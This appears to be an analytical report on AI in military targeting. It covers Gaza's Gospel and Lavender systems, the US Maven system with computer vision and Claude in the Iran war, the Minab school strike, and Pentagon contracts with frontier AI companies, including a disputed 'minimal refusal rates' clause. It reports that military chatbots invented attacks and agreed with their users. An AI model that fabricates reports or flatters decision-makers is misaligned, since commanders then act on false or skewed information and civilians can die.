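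The most obvious change was in what the army was willing to bomb. In the first five days of the 2023 war it struck 2,687 targets, and by its own count 1,329 of them were "power targets", such as residential towers and public buildings. It had struck only nine power targets in the 2021 war. Sources told +972 Magazine that the army bombed such targets mainly to put pressure on Palestinian society. Compared with the 2021 war, the army struck about 401 more targets a day, including about 265 more power targets, so power targets account for roughly two-thirds of the early increase. Residential towers are not hard to find, though the Gospel may have helped to find some of the power targets.

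The army also relaxed its rules on homes. A security official said that in earlier operations, an attack expected to kill up to five civilians in a house might be approved, but only if a senior Hamas commander lived there. After October 7, sources said, officers could mark the homes of Hamas members of any rank as targets. The army stopped firing small warning shots at the roofs of buildings it believed held enemies. It accepted hundreds of civilian deaths to kill a single top commander.

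The software and the looser rules reinforced each other, so responsibility for the strikes on junior members' homes can't be neatly divided between them. Under the old rules, a list of 37,000 mostly junior suspects would have led to few strikes on homes. Without the software, matching that many people to addresses would have taken thousands of analysts or much more time. For power targets, the decision to bomb them explains most of the rise.

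### Military results and civilian deaths

The Gospel and Lavender very probably increased the number of targets the Israeli army could process. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023. It is much less clear whether this brought Israel closer to its aim of eradicating Hamas.

By late November 2023 the Israeli army estimated that it had killed 1,000 to 3,000 militants, or 3 to 10 percent of the membership it attributed to Hamas. Some of them died in ground fighting, where Lavender would have mattered less. +972 Magazine found that the bombing in the first days of the war did very little damage to Hamas's military infrastructure in northern Gaza. In its account of its tools, the army still describes Hamas as having tens of thousands of militants, though that sentence may date from the first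 version in June 2024.

Killing junior members at home may also have brought little military benefit per strike. Senior commanders usually went into the tunnels when a war began, so the people the system could find most easily were often the least important. A count of targets gives a junior member's house the same weight as a rocket launcher.

The civilian losses are far better documented. When a truce began on November 24, 2023, Gaza's Hamas-run Government Media Office had counted 14,800 dead, including about 6,000 children and 4,000 women. +972 Magazine notes that Gaza's official death counts do not differ much from Israeli estimates. If the total includes the militants the army said it had killed, they made up between 7 and 20 percent of the dead. According to UN data, at least 312 families had lost ten or more members by November 11, compared with 20 families in the whole 2014 war.

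These deaths cannot all be attributed to AI, because the army also chose the bombs, when to strike and how many civilians it would accept killing. The army told the Associated Press that its AI tools produced more targets without reducing accuracy and had often reduced civilian casualties. That could be true of particular strikes, if better intelligence showed that a house was empty or that a suspect was a civilian. But the army has not published error rates or a comparison of strikes planned with and without the tools.

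## Computer vision and language models in the US Maven system

Neither the US military nor the Israeli army has published a comparison of strikes planned with and without AI. But one official has given separate figures for computer vision and language models in the Maven Smart System, which allow the most direct comparison available of the two in the same targeting software.

Much of what the public knows about Maven comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote the 2026 book *Project Maven*. Her account is hard to check. Kraus (2026) notes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that the program's budget is classified and that the Pentagon has exempted the program from public-records requests for years. He also says some of her sources may have given her a curated view.

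### One target's path through Maven

Maven puts reports from different sources on one digital map. If a mobile missile launcher leaves a tunnel in Iran, for example, these could include a satellite photograph, drone video and the crew's intercepted radio calls. In 2024, Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, and CSIS reports that the number has since grown significantly.

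A computer vision model searches the pictures, draws a yellow box around the launcher and labels it. There are too many pictures for people to search. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review the images it collects in a single day, so keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts.

An analyst then accepts or rejects the detection. If the analyst accepts it, a recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could hit the launcher, using criteria such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through the sensors. Analysts can store their damage assessment in Maven, and a launcher that survived can go back on the list.

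None of these steps requires a language model. Soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps completed a simple version of the process in the summer of 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes how a program scanned satellite images and picked out an old tank. After the soldiers confirmed its choice, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

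The detectors worked badly at first. Manson says in Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that in Somalia they processed each video frame separately, so the boxes flickered on and off and distracted the analysts. Kraus says more than half of the detections were wrong even after operators there began to find them useful.

Manson also told The Wire China that detectors trained on desert footage fell to 30 percent accuracy or lower in the green landscape of the Philippines. In Ukraine they failed to recognize tanks in snow. They also couldn't tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret, so they were no use for assessing damage. Accuracy recovered from 10–30 percent after companies retrained the models on pictures of the Russian column heading for Kyiv. Iran's dry terrain, which is closer to the original training footage, may have helped Maven's detectors there.

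Some failures had nothing to do with AI. Manson says in Fresh Air's *America's first AI-fueled war is unfolding right now in Iran* (2026) that Maven often took eight seconds to load during the Ukraine effort because its data crossed the Atlantic up to four times. Engineers fixed the delay by improving the network.

### What the language model adds

In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Manson says that language models speed up the steps between a detection and a decision. Claude does not draw the yellow boxes that mark detections, but Manson told Fresh Air that it can help with everything short of signing off on a target, including drafting courses of action and pairing weapons with targets.

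CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documents that name several tools. Maven Threads works with documents that users upload, for example by summarizing a stack of intelligence reports. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can draw on an organization's own information. Maven Logic lets staff build functions that call a language model, without having to write code.

A detector reports that a launcher was at a certain place at a certain time. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told Manson that a language model can take in thousands of such detections and find patterns across time, such as launchers leaving the same tunnel every third night. Conventional software could find that pattern too if a programmer knew what to look for, but an officer can ask a language model in plain English.

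Maven also helps staff check what intelligence they may share with each ally, a process that CSIS calls notoriously slow. It tracks requests, sends out approved material and includes a library of the sharing rules that runs on a language model. This could be an advantage in a war fought with allies, but there appears to be no published measure of the time it saves.

Language models also introduce their own errors. Manson told Fresh Air that military users had seen chatbots report attacks that never happened, and that the models tend to agree with the user. Officials told her that the software checks its answers for such problems, including a bias toward escalation, before displaying them. She had not seen these checks at work.

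### Where the time and staff savings came from

Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven until 2021, said in a March 2026 interview that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. These figures probably don't come from a time study. If they are roughly right, even instant analysis would have saved only three of every 100 hours of work, while cutting the data gathering from 97 hours to 7 would have made the analysts ten times as fast.

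Computer vision saves some of that gathering time because people no longer have to search every image. A shared map saves more and requires no AI. Before Maven, staff moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. A tenfold gain that officials attribute to computer vision may therefore come partly from putting all the data in one place.

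Maven's most impressive exercise result comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series in which the 18th Airborne Corps tested the system in simulations and later in live fire at practice targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that roughly 20 people matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000. The research ran from June 2023 to February 2024, and the AI it describes is computer vision. Claude was not yet on classified networks, so it can't have caused the hundredfold reduction in staff.

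Probasco also credits software that passes a request from analyst to commander to firing unit, which people had done by hand. Developers revised Maven every 90 days and sat beside the soldiers during exercises. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm had become less accurate, they switched it off. The exercise is strong evidence that Maven could save a lot of labor without a frontier model, but it doesn't show how much of that saving came from computer vision.

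The exercise also does not show that 20 people could run a war. Probasco does not say how she or the Army measured performance, and practice targets do not hide or shoot back. The 2003 cell also had computers two decades older and far fewer satellites. Manson told Fresh Air that a senior commander who used Maven in 2023 gave it a C-plus.

Before Claude was added, Maven's use in combat was more modest. Manson reports that Maven helped narrow down some of the targets in the February 2024 strikes on Iraq and Syria. In the Ukraine effort, the Americans once identified a target that Ukrainian forces hit 18 minutes later.

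### The official's three numbers

The unnamed NGA official who said computer vision made targeting ten times faster, and language models five times faster again, also gave daily totals. According to Steckler, citing Manson's book, the process handled fewer than 100 targets a day at first, 1,000 with computer vision, and 5,000 once Maven had Claude. The table shows what these totals imply.

| Tools | Targets a day | Gain as a ratio | Added targets a day | Time for 1,000 targets |
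|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | under 100 | – | – | over 10 days |
| Computer vision | 1,000 | over 10 | over 900 | 1 day |
| Computer vision and a language model | 5,000 | 5 | 4,000 | 4.8 hours |

Computer vision's proportional gain is at least twice the language model's, but the language model adds more than four times as many targets. For a list of 1,000 targets, computer vision saves at least nine days, about 11 times the 19 hours that the language model saves.

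The right measure depends on what the force lacks. If it has a few thousand targets to prepare, computer vision provides most of the benefit. The language model's 4,000 extra targets a day help only a force that has that many worthwhile targets and enough weapons and crews to attack them, or one that needs to sort through thousands of candidates to find a few good ones.

The daily totals have the same weaknesses as the official's ratios, and they are suspiciously round. They may describe Maven's capacity rather than its actual output, since GZERO Media (2026) reports them as targets that Maven "could process". The official worked for the agency that produced Maven's computer vision models, while a different Pentagon office managed the text functions. The official may therefore have known less about the gain from the language model than about the gain from computer vision.

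CSIS describes the 1,000 targets struck on the first day in Iran as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That is hard to reconcile with earlier US air campaigns. According to Fresh Air, the first day in Iran was nearly double the scale of the opening of the 2003 Iraq campaign. If so, US forces could already hit more than 500 targets in a day in 2003, without modern AI. "Fewer than 100" more plausibly refers to the number of targets that staff could develop from scratch in a day.

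The Ukraine effort provides a partial check. Kraus reports that in 2022, when Maven had computer vision but no language model, the 18th Airborne Corps passed 70 targets to Ukraine on some days and 267 on its best day. That peak is well above the official's starting figure but only about a quarter of 1,000. Only one corps was involved, the ally it was helping had few long-range launchers, and its detectors had only just been trained to recognize Russian tanks, so the system may have reached 1,000 later, though no public record shows that it did.

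### Targets processed and targets struck in Iran

According to the White House, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day. Bateman and Manson report that Central Command had struck about 6,000 by the tenth day, so the pace fell as the war went on.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | about 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days 2–10 | about 5,000 | 560 |
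| Days 11–38 | about 7,000 | 250 |

By the official's numbers, computer vision alone would have supplied almost three times the targets needed on an average day and nearly enough for the first day. The extra 4,000 targets a day from the language model would have gone unused.

That inference could be wrong, because US forces do not strike every target they process. Staff reject targets that turn out to be empty, unlawful or unimportant. Probasco writes that Army leaders hoped for 1,000 decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. Nobody has published the share of processed targets that US forces struck. If it was one in three, they had to process about 1,000 targets on an average day, which computer vision could just manage. If it was one in ten, they had to process 3,400 and would have needed the language model.

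However, staff did not have to develop the first day's 1,000 targets that day. Even at the old rate of 100 a day, they could have prepared them in ten days before the war. The same staff could have prepared all 13,000 by starting three months before the war and continuing through it. Early preparation works well for factories, which do not move, and the White House count includes 1,450 industrial targets. But it does not work for mobile launchers, and a list prepared months earlier may be out of date.

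The falling pace of strikes also suggests that targeting software was not the main limit. Staff usually get faster with practice, so if they had been the bottleneck, the pace should have held steady or risen. A shortage of weapons, tired crews or a lack of targets worth hitting would explain the decline better.

US forces therefore probably didn't need a language model to strike as many targets as they did, unless they rejected most of the targets they processed. The model may still have let fewer people do the work, helped them choose better targets or shortened the search for moving ones, but strike counts don't measure these effects.

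People close to the subject disagree about how much credit AI deserves. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells Maven, said that people would remember Iran as the first large combat operation "really driven" by AI, according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). Manson, who has no commercial interest in Maven, told Hendrix that the first day's total "doesn't have to be because of AI". At a Council on Foreign Relations panel, Steven Feldstein said that the scale of AI targeting was new, though other armies had used it before.

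### Claude's role in Iran

Central Command's leader, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed in March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" in Iran. He did not name them, but Manson reports that they included both Maven's computer vision and Claude. Central Command said AI had cut some tasks from days or hours to seconds, but did not distinguish the effect of computer vision from that of Claude.

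Accounts differ on Claude's role in targeting. The Wall Street Journal report that Olson relayed lists target identification among Claude's uses. According to Klare, commanders can use Maven with Claude to generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. But Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* reports that Claude does not recommend targets directly and instead helps to coordinate Maven's other parts. That article is a shorter version of the Forecast International analysis, and both rely on the journalist Shashank Joshi for this point, so they are not independent evidence.

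The accounts may describe the same thing in different words. If an officer asked for every radar station near a port, most important first, Claude could list and rank stations that detectors and analysts had already found and entered in a database. A person would still decide what to strike, but Claude's ranking would influence which targets people looked at first, and they might never look at a station it left out.

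Defense One also calls Claude an add-on rather than a necessary component, because Maven's software for combining data and assessing damage is older than any large language model. Maven could indeed run without Claude, as it did until late 2024, but that doesn't show how much slower the staff would be. If the NGA official is right, they would process a fifth as many targets.

The Pentagon has not disclosed the most useful facts, which are how many of the 13,000 targets involved Claude, how often staff accepted its suggestions and how often it was wrong. Anthropic may not know either, since Manson reports that the company can't see every use of its model on classified networks. Central Command used Claude hours after President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using it. Olson says the tool was too deeply built into Pentagon systems to remove quickly, which shows that the Pentagon depended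 on it but doesn't show a military advantage.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. The press reported that the Pentagon had used Claude in the operation, but sources disagree about the software involved. Kraus writes that Maven reportedly supported the raid, while CSIS says that Claude worked through an unspecified Palantir system. Steckler finds that how Claude was used remains unclear.

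A raid to seize one man depends on knowing where he sleeps, who guards him and how to get out, much more than on how many targets a system can process in a day. A language model could have summarized reports about his movements or compared plans, but no public account shows that Claude did either, or that its answers changed the plan. The raid's success is therefore very weak evidence for the value of frontier models.

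### The Minab school strike

A US Tomahawk missile hit the girls' school in Minab, and estimates of the dead range from more than 165 to nearly 200. An outdated Defense Intelligence Agency record still listed the school as part of the neighboring military base.

Officials and analysts disagree about AI's part in the error. Klare reports a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. He also quotes officials who told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to "human error in wartime". RUSI likewise blames people, but says AI tools were almost certainly involved in tracking or modeling the target, or in choosing the weapon.

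All three accounts could be true. Software could have compiled a list that included an old record, and the people responsible could have failed to check it. An "AI-generated list" might mean that a model proposed the school, or only that it retrieved every building recorded as part of the base. In the second case, a conventional database search would also have returned the school.

There is little evidence against Claude in particular. A local news outlet, Week in Worcester, quoted a Pentagon logistics programmer who said the department had built a "Claude-based system" into many core decisions. Forecast International considers this description inaccurate because Palantir added Claude to an existing system.

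Forecast International and Defense One instead blame speed, arguing that Maven let Central Command select targets faster than people could verify them against NGA's data. If 20 people each spent a 12-hour shift only checking targets, they could give each target 2.4 hours of work at 100 targets a day, about 14 minutes at 1,000, and less than 3 minutes at 5,000. The language model's fivefold gain would then reduce accuracy unless the force also hired more people to check targets or the model reliably did some of the checking.

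One Army artillery officer described clicking "Accept. Accept. Accept." as detections appeared on his screen. According to GZERO Media, he had little insight into why the software had flagged them. Computer vision can put people under pressure to approve detections quickly even without a language model, and the 20-second checks of Lavender's names in Gaza suggest similar pressure.

Still, speed explains the Minab strike less well than it might explain a mistake in the third week of the war, because the missile hit a fixed building on the first day. If the building was already on a target list before the war, staff may have had months or years to notice the fence around it. Such errors also happen without AI. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had marked the wrong building on a map.

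AI might have prevented the strike. Manson points out that if a public map showed the building as a school, software could have compared that map with the military's records and raised a warning. A language model could do this across many kinds of sources, though a simple program that matches coordinates might have been enough. Such a check would improve accuracy, which none of the official's three numbers measure.

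The Pentagon would have to say when the building was added to the target list, who reviewed it and what the software showed the reviewers to settle the dispute. No final report on the strike appears to be public.

### Faster strikes and the aims of the war

Klare reports that US officials see Maven's speed as an advantage because it lets them destroy Iran's forces faster than Iran can rebuild them. This benefit is plausible, since Iran has no time to replace an air defense battery's radar if US forces hit the battery again within hours.

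The war's results were much less favorable. By late March, Central Command had struck more than 9,000 targets, yet Iran was still fighting and had closed the Strait of Hormuz. Defense One, citing Joshi, argues that the campaign lacked a "causal mechanism" linking the targets to the aims of the war. Without one, a force that processes targets five times as fast may finish its list sooner without getting closer to those aims.

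This doesn't favor either kind of AI. Computer vision and Claude may both have worked well in a campaign whose aims bombing could not achieve. With slower software, the US might have done no better, and possibly worse.

Only a general-purpose model could plausibly help with strategic questions, such as whether an enemy will keep fighting after it loses its air defenses. Manson told Bateman that the US military has begun testing reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, on such questions. There is no public evidence that anyone consulted Claude on whether to attack Iran. Its tendency to agree with users would be most dangerous in a decision like that, because a leader who asks whether a short war will succeed has often already decided that it will.

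## The 2024–2025 defense contracts with frontier AI companies

Several deals brought the makers of frontier models into defense work in 2024 and 2025, including the partnership between companies through which Claude reached Maven. The largest by maximum value were four awards in the summer of 2025 to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each was worth up to $200 million, but the Pentagon committed just under $2 million to each company at the time of the awards. The awards are good evidence that the US military wanted frontier models, but weak evidence that the models have given it an advantage.

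### From usage bans to defense deals

| Date | Deal | Buyer | Sum | Stated purpose | Kind of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI drops its ban on "military and warfare" use | None | None | Allow some national security work | Frontier |
| November 2024 | Meta opens Llama to US defense users | None | Free to download | National security work in general | Open-weight |
| November 2024 | Anthropic and Palantir bring Claude to classified networks | US defense and intelligence agencies | Not published | Data analysis and decision support | Frontier |
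| December 2024 | OpenAI and Anduril become partners | None announced | Not published | Defense against drones | Frontier, adapted with drone data |
| March 2025 | Scale AI leads Thunderforge | Defense Innovation Unit | Not published | Planning campaigns | Language models with simulation software |
| June 2025 | Award to OpenAI | Pentagon's central AI office | $200 million ceiling | Prototypes for combat and office work | Frontier |
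| July 2025 | Awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI | Pentagon's central AI office | $200 million ceiling each | Prototypes for combat and office work | Frontier |

TechRadar reports that, according to OpenAI employees, the Pentagon used OpenAI's models before the company dropped its ban on military use. It had access through Microsoft, whose license did not include the ban, the employees said. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that Google dropped a similar ban on weapons and surveillance work in 2025.

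Meta sold nothing to the Pentagon. Anyone could already download Llama, so the company only changed what its license allowed.

The Anthropic–Palantir partnership mattered more. Palantir's commercial customers can choose among many language models, but CSIS notes that few models are available on classified networks and that Anthropic was the first frontier company to put its models there. Maven's reliance on Claude therefore doesn't show that Claude was better at the work than competing models.

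The partnership between OpenAI and Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, is harder to classify. Newsio's *OpenAI wins $200 million U.S. defense contract* (2025) gives the partnership's purpose only as "national security missions", but the companies announced that they would work on defense against drones, using Anduril's data on drone attacks. Language models are too slow to aim at a flying drone, but an OpenAI model could summarize warnings for the people on duty or help engineers train a small, fast detector, which would be narrow AI.

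Thunderforge comes closest to using general-purpose AI for a headquarters' central work. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, chose Scale AI to combine language models supplied through Microsoft with Anduril's software. Planners were to describe a situation, receive several courses of action and test them in simulations. The first users were to be the US commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. There appears to be no published comparison of plans made with and without Thunderforge.

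### The four $200 million awards

OpenAI's award, listed in the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), came a month before those of the other three companies. The department's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC. xAI must have signed through AIQ Phase, because the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced xAI's award the same day.

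In that announcement, CDAO (2025) says the purpose is to develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas", meaning software in which a model carries out several steps of a task by itself. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon did not name the missions. According to R&D World, OpenAI stressed office work and wanted to reduce government employees' paperwork and find out how frontier AI could change the Pentagon's administration. Google's offer included specialized chips and secure cloud systems, according to TechRepublic, so part of any payment to Google might buy computing power rather than a model.

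Headlines about these awards easily mislead because they confuse contract ceilings with obligations and budget requests. An obligation is money the government has legally committed. A budget request is money the administration asks Congress for, which Congress can refuse.

The Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 for each award, about 1 percent of the award's $200 million ceiling. Across all four awards, it obligated about $8 million of a possible $800 million. Breaking Defense (2025) pointed out that the total would reach $800 million only if the Pentagon exercised every option, which was not guaranteed. NBC News describes the $2 million as a floor for each company, with the payout depending on how the partnership goes.

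Nine months later, on March 31, 2026, HigherGov's procurement record *HQ08832590012* still showed a total of $2.0 million obligated to OpenAI, almost unchanged. An amendment had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its potential value by one dollar. HigherGov's records for Anthropic (*HQ08832590014*) and Google (*HQ08832590013*) show the original sum, but they date from August 2025 and would not include any later payments. Public records may also leave out money for classified work.

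The military can also pay for the same models outside the four awards. In October 2025, US Cyber Command obligated $3.5 million to OpenAI for "AI platform training", according to HigherGov. The military committed more money through this small award than through the one with the $200 million ceiling. Claude was nearly free for a time, after the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, announced in August 2025 that Anthropic would supply it to all three branches of government for $1 (GSA (2025)). The Pentagon also gets access to Claude through Palantir, so some of what it pays Palantir may go to Anthropic. Low spending on the four awards therefore doesn't prove that the military made little use of the models.

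Little about how the Pentagon chose the companies suggests that it had first measured the models' military value. Planning began under President Biden, but Glenn Parham, who worked on the contracts until March 2025, told NBC News that nobody had discussed xAI before he left. DefenseScoop asked whether and how the Pentagon had vetted the models before the awards and did not get a full answer. The Pentagon set the same ceiling for all four companies and obligated the same amount to each, to the dollar, although their products differ. A buyer that had ranked them by performance would more likely have paid them different amounts.

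### What the released contracts require

The Intercept sued for the contracts under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Under the four agreements, the companies build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The published passages don't include a way to measure military advantage.

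The prototypes are for uses that include "warfighting", automated decision-making, logistics and intelligence. The contracts also call for repeatedly refining the models in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, told The Intercept that engineers are working with the military on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". Goodfriend's description goes further than the contract passages The Intercept quotes, which do not mention targeting. An "autonomous system" could be an attack drone, a supply vehicle or a program that defends a network. The redacted pages may support Goodfriend's description.

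Much of the contracts' text covers what the Pentagon and the companies will tell each other. The Pentagon may give the companies test data for military tasks, briefings on operations and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies comment on those plans, report how well their models perform, and forecast what future models will do. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI. Some of the meetings for these exchanges are classified.

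Engineers and policy experts from all four companies take part in tabletop exercises, in which people talk or play through an imagined crisis. Together with the test data, these exercises could be used to compare how the same staff perform with and without a model. No such comparison is public, and it is unclear whether anyone has made one.

The companies must also forecast how their own future models might cause harm or be misused. The reasons given in the contracts are the companies' experience and the need "to avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they judge the risks of their own products. She also says their forecasts so far contain little evidence and emphasize risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. The companies know their unreleased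 models better than outsiders can, which makes their forecasts useful to the Pentagon, but only an independent test could show whether the forecasts leave out anything inconvenient.

Later versions of the contracts added products and services, and the government redacted their descriptions. The largest change, in early 2026, extended the contracts to classified networks. Anthropic refused to sign without contractual bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and signed with the other three companies.

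The Intercept had received only one of these classified-network agreements, OpenAI's amendment of February 27, 2026. It provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region. This suggests that neither side expected military staff to get full value from the model without help. If the staff's work improves, some of the credit may belong to the engineers, who could also fix a data link or write ordinary software.

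The amendment's section on "System Oversight" is entirely redacted. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network agreements, so this is only weak evidence that the companies' agreements lack one.

OpenAI says the signed agreement bars using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) argues that the wording ultimately allows any use the government considers legal. If OpenAI is right, the agreement keeps its models out of the final stage of an attack, where narrow AI has its best results, but still allows their use in analysis and planning. Outsiders cannot determine which reading is correct while much of the text is redacted.

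### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

Developers train frontier models to refuse some requests. The public version of ChatGPT, for example, refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritize targets for drone strikes. Object detectors are not trained to refuse and will mark a tank in any picture that shows one. Refusals may therefore handicap general-purpose models in war, and the Pentagon tried to reduce them.

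Version P00003 of OpenAI's contract, one of the released documents, requires the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". It defines these as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates", but does not describe the requests they should accept.

OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that this became part of the contract. OpenAI says the document appears to be an early Pentagon draft, and that the Pentagon agreed to remove the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

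There are reasons to doubt the denials. The Intercept asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A separate paper, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded version P00003 that day. The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and days later said the document was not final. The lawyer promised the correct version but gave no date.

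The signed paper would fit OpenAI's account if the two sides had removed the phrase and then reused the number P00003. The Pentagon's denial is narrower than OpenAI's because it covers only active contracts. It would be true even if an earlier version had contained the clause. The amendment of February 27 has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted the text beneath it. The Intercept sued OpenAI in 2024 over the use of its articles as training data, but the documents came from the government. Publishing the signed version would show who is right.

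According to both accounts, the Pentagon asked for such models. Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means few or no safeguards, but it could also mean fewer mistaken refusals, such as refusing to summarize a report about explosives for an analyst. Either way, the request shows that some officials expected ordinary commercial models to refuse too much, but not how often refusals had delayed anyone's work.

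### Spending on frontier models, Maven and drones

| Program | Contract ceiling | Money committed or received | Request for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four frontier AI awards | $800 million | $8 million obligated at award | – |
| Maven | over $1 billion | – | $2.3 billion, with the Joint Fires Network |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (drones) | – | $225.9 million for fiscal 2026 | up to $54.6 billion |

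Only figures in the same column are comparable. According to CSIS, the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025. That is more than the ceilings of all four frontier companies combined and over five times that of any one. The gap per year may be smaller because the contracts cover different periods.

The $2.3 billion is a one-year request for both Maven and the Joint Fires Network, another battle management system, and CSIS doesn't give Maven's share. The money also can't count as spending on narrow AI, because the request doesn't separate Maven's computer vision from the rest of Maven.

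The figures for drones are much larger. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group took over the work of the Replicator Initiative in 2025. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the group received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026 and that the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion for it for fiscal 2027, about 242 times as much. The whole request for drones and defenses against them was $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

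The group's requested budget is 68 times the combined ceilings of the four frontier awards, but that ratio is a poor measure of AI spending. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion would pay for all work on unmanned systems, including purchases, operations, training and maintenance. AI also accounts for less than half the cost of a drone. A $300 guidance module makes up 38 percent of the price of an $800 attack drone and 1 percent of the price of a $30,000 one.

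Still, about 1.5 percent of the $54.6 billion would exceed $800 million, the most the frontier companies could receive under the four awards. The request therefore probably included more than $800 million for AI on drones. Much of that AI would be narrow, judging by the drones used in Ukraine, though the published figures don't specify the models.

Congress may not provide the money. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that the drone plans relied on a separate $350 billion bill, and that if it failed, the Pentagon would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect the drone plans. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its spending bill, *Defense, 2027*, lists drones among the priorities. The committee moved nearly $69 billion that the administration had requested as one-time spending into the regular budget, but that is only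 about a fifth of the $350 billion and must also pay for other programs, such as missile defense.

The drone group's $225.9 million for 2026, which the Pentagon already had, was about 28 times the $8 million that the Pentagon first obligated to the four frontier companies. This comparison is more cautious, but it again sets a budget for whole drones against payments for software, in different years.

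### Contracts as evidence of value

A contract shows that the buyer expects some benefit or wants to keep open the chance of one. The second motive fits the four awards well because they are "other transaction" agreements, a flexible kind of contract for prototypes. If a prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can order the finished product without holding a new competition. If a successful prototype would be worth $100 million to the Pentagon, paying $2 million to try it makes sense when the chance of success is above 2 percent. An official could therefore have signed all four agreements while expecting most to fail.

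Large funding requests can also follow poor results. Defense One (2026) describes the Replicator Initiative as struggling by 2025 and says Congress criticized its stalled progress. The administration then requested far more money for Replicator's successor than Replicator had received. Officials may have had good reasons, such as the success of drones in Ukraine, but the request isn't evidence that Replicator had worked.

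A renewal is better evidence of usefulness than a first contract because the buyer has seen the product in use. In March 2026, after US forces had used Maven for years, the Pentagon decided to make it a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget. The decision is good evidence that commanders find Maven useful, though it doesn't show which of its components they value. Maven now serves a wider effort to connect US forces' sensors and commands. An April 2025 audit cited by CSIS found that the Pentagon had not yet set concrete goals for that effort or tracked its progress.

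By the same reasoning, the early 2026 agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI are better evidence than the 2025 awards, since the Pentagon had by then worked with the companies' prototypes for several months. But the Pentagon also needed a replacement quickly, because it had just fallen out with the only company whose model ran in Maven. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called his company's agreement "definitely rushed". The haste suggests that the Pentagon did not want to be without a frontier model on its classified networks, but it isn't evidence of how much worse its staff would have worked with a weaker model.

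## Everyday military use of frontier models and the replacement of Claude

Far more US military staff use frontier models for office work than for finding targets. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that about 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial chatbots, by September 2026. That month, a Pentagon official said Maven had more than 100,000 users. Any benefit to the US military from frontier models outside targeting should show up on GenAI.mil, but the Pentagon appears to have published only user numbers and no measured results.

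### GenAI.mil and its users

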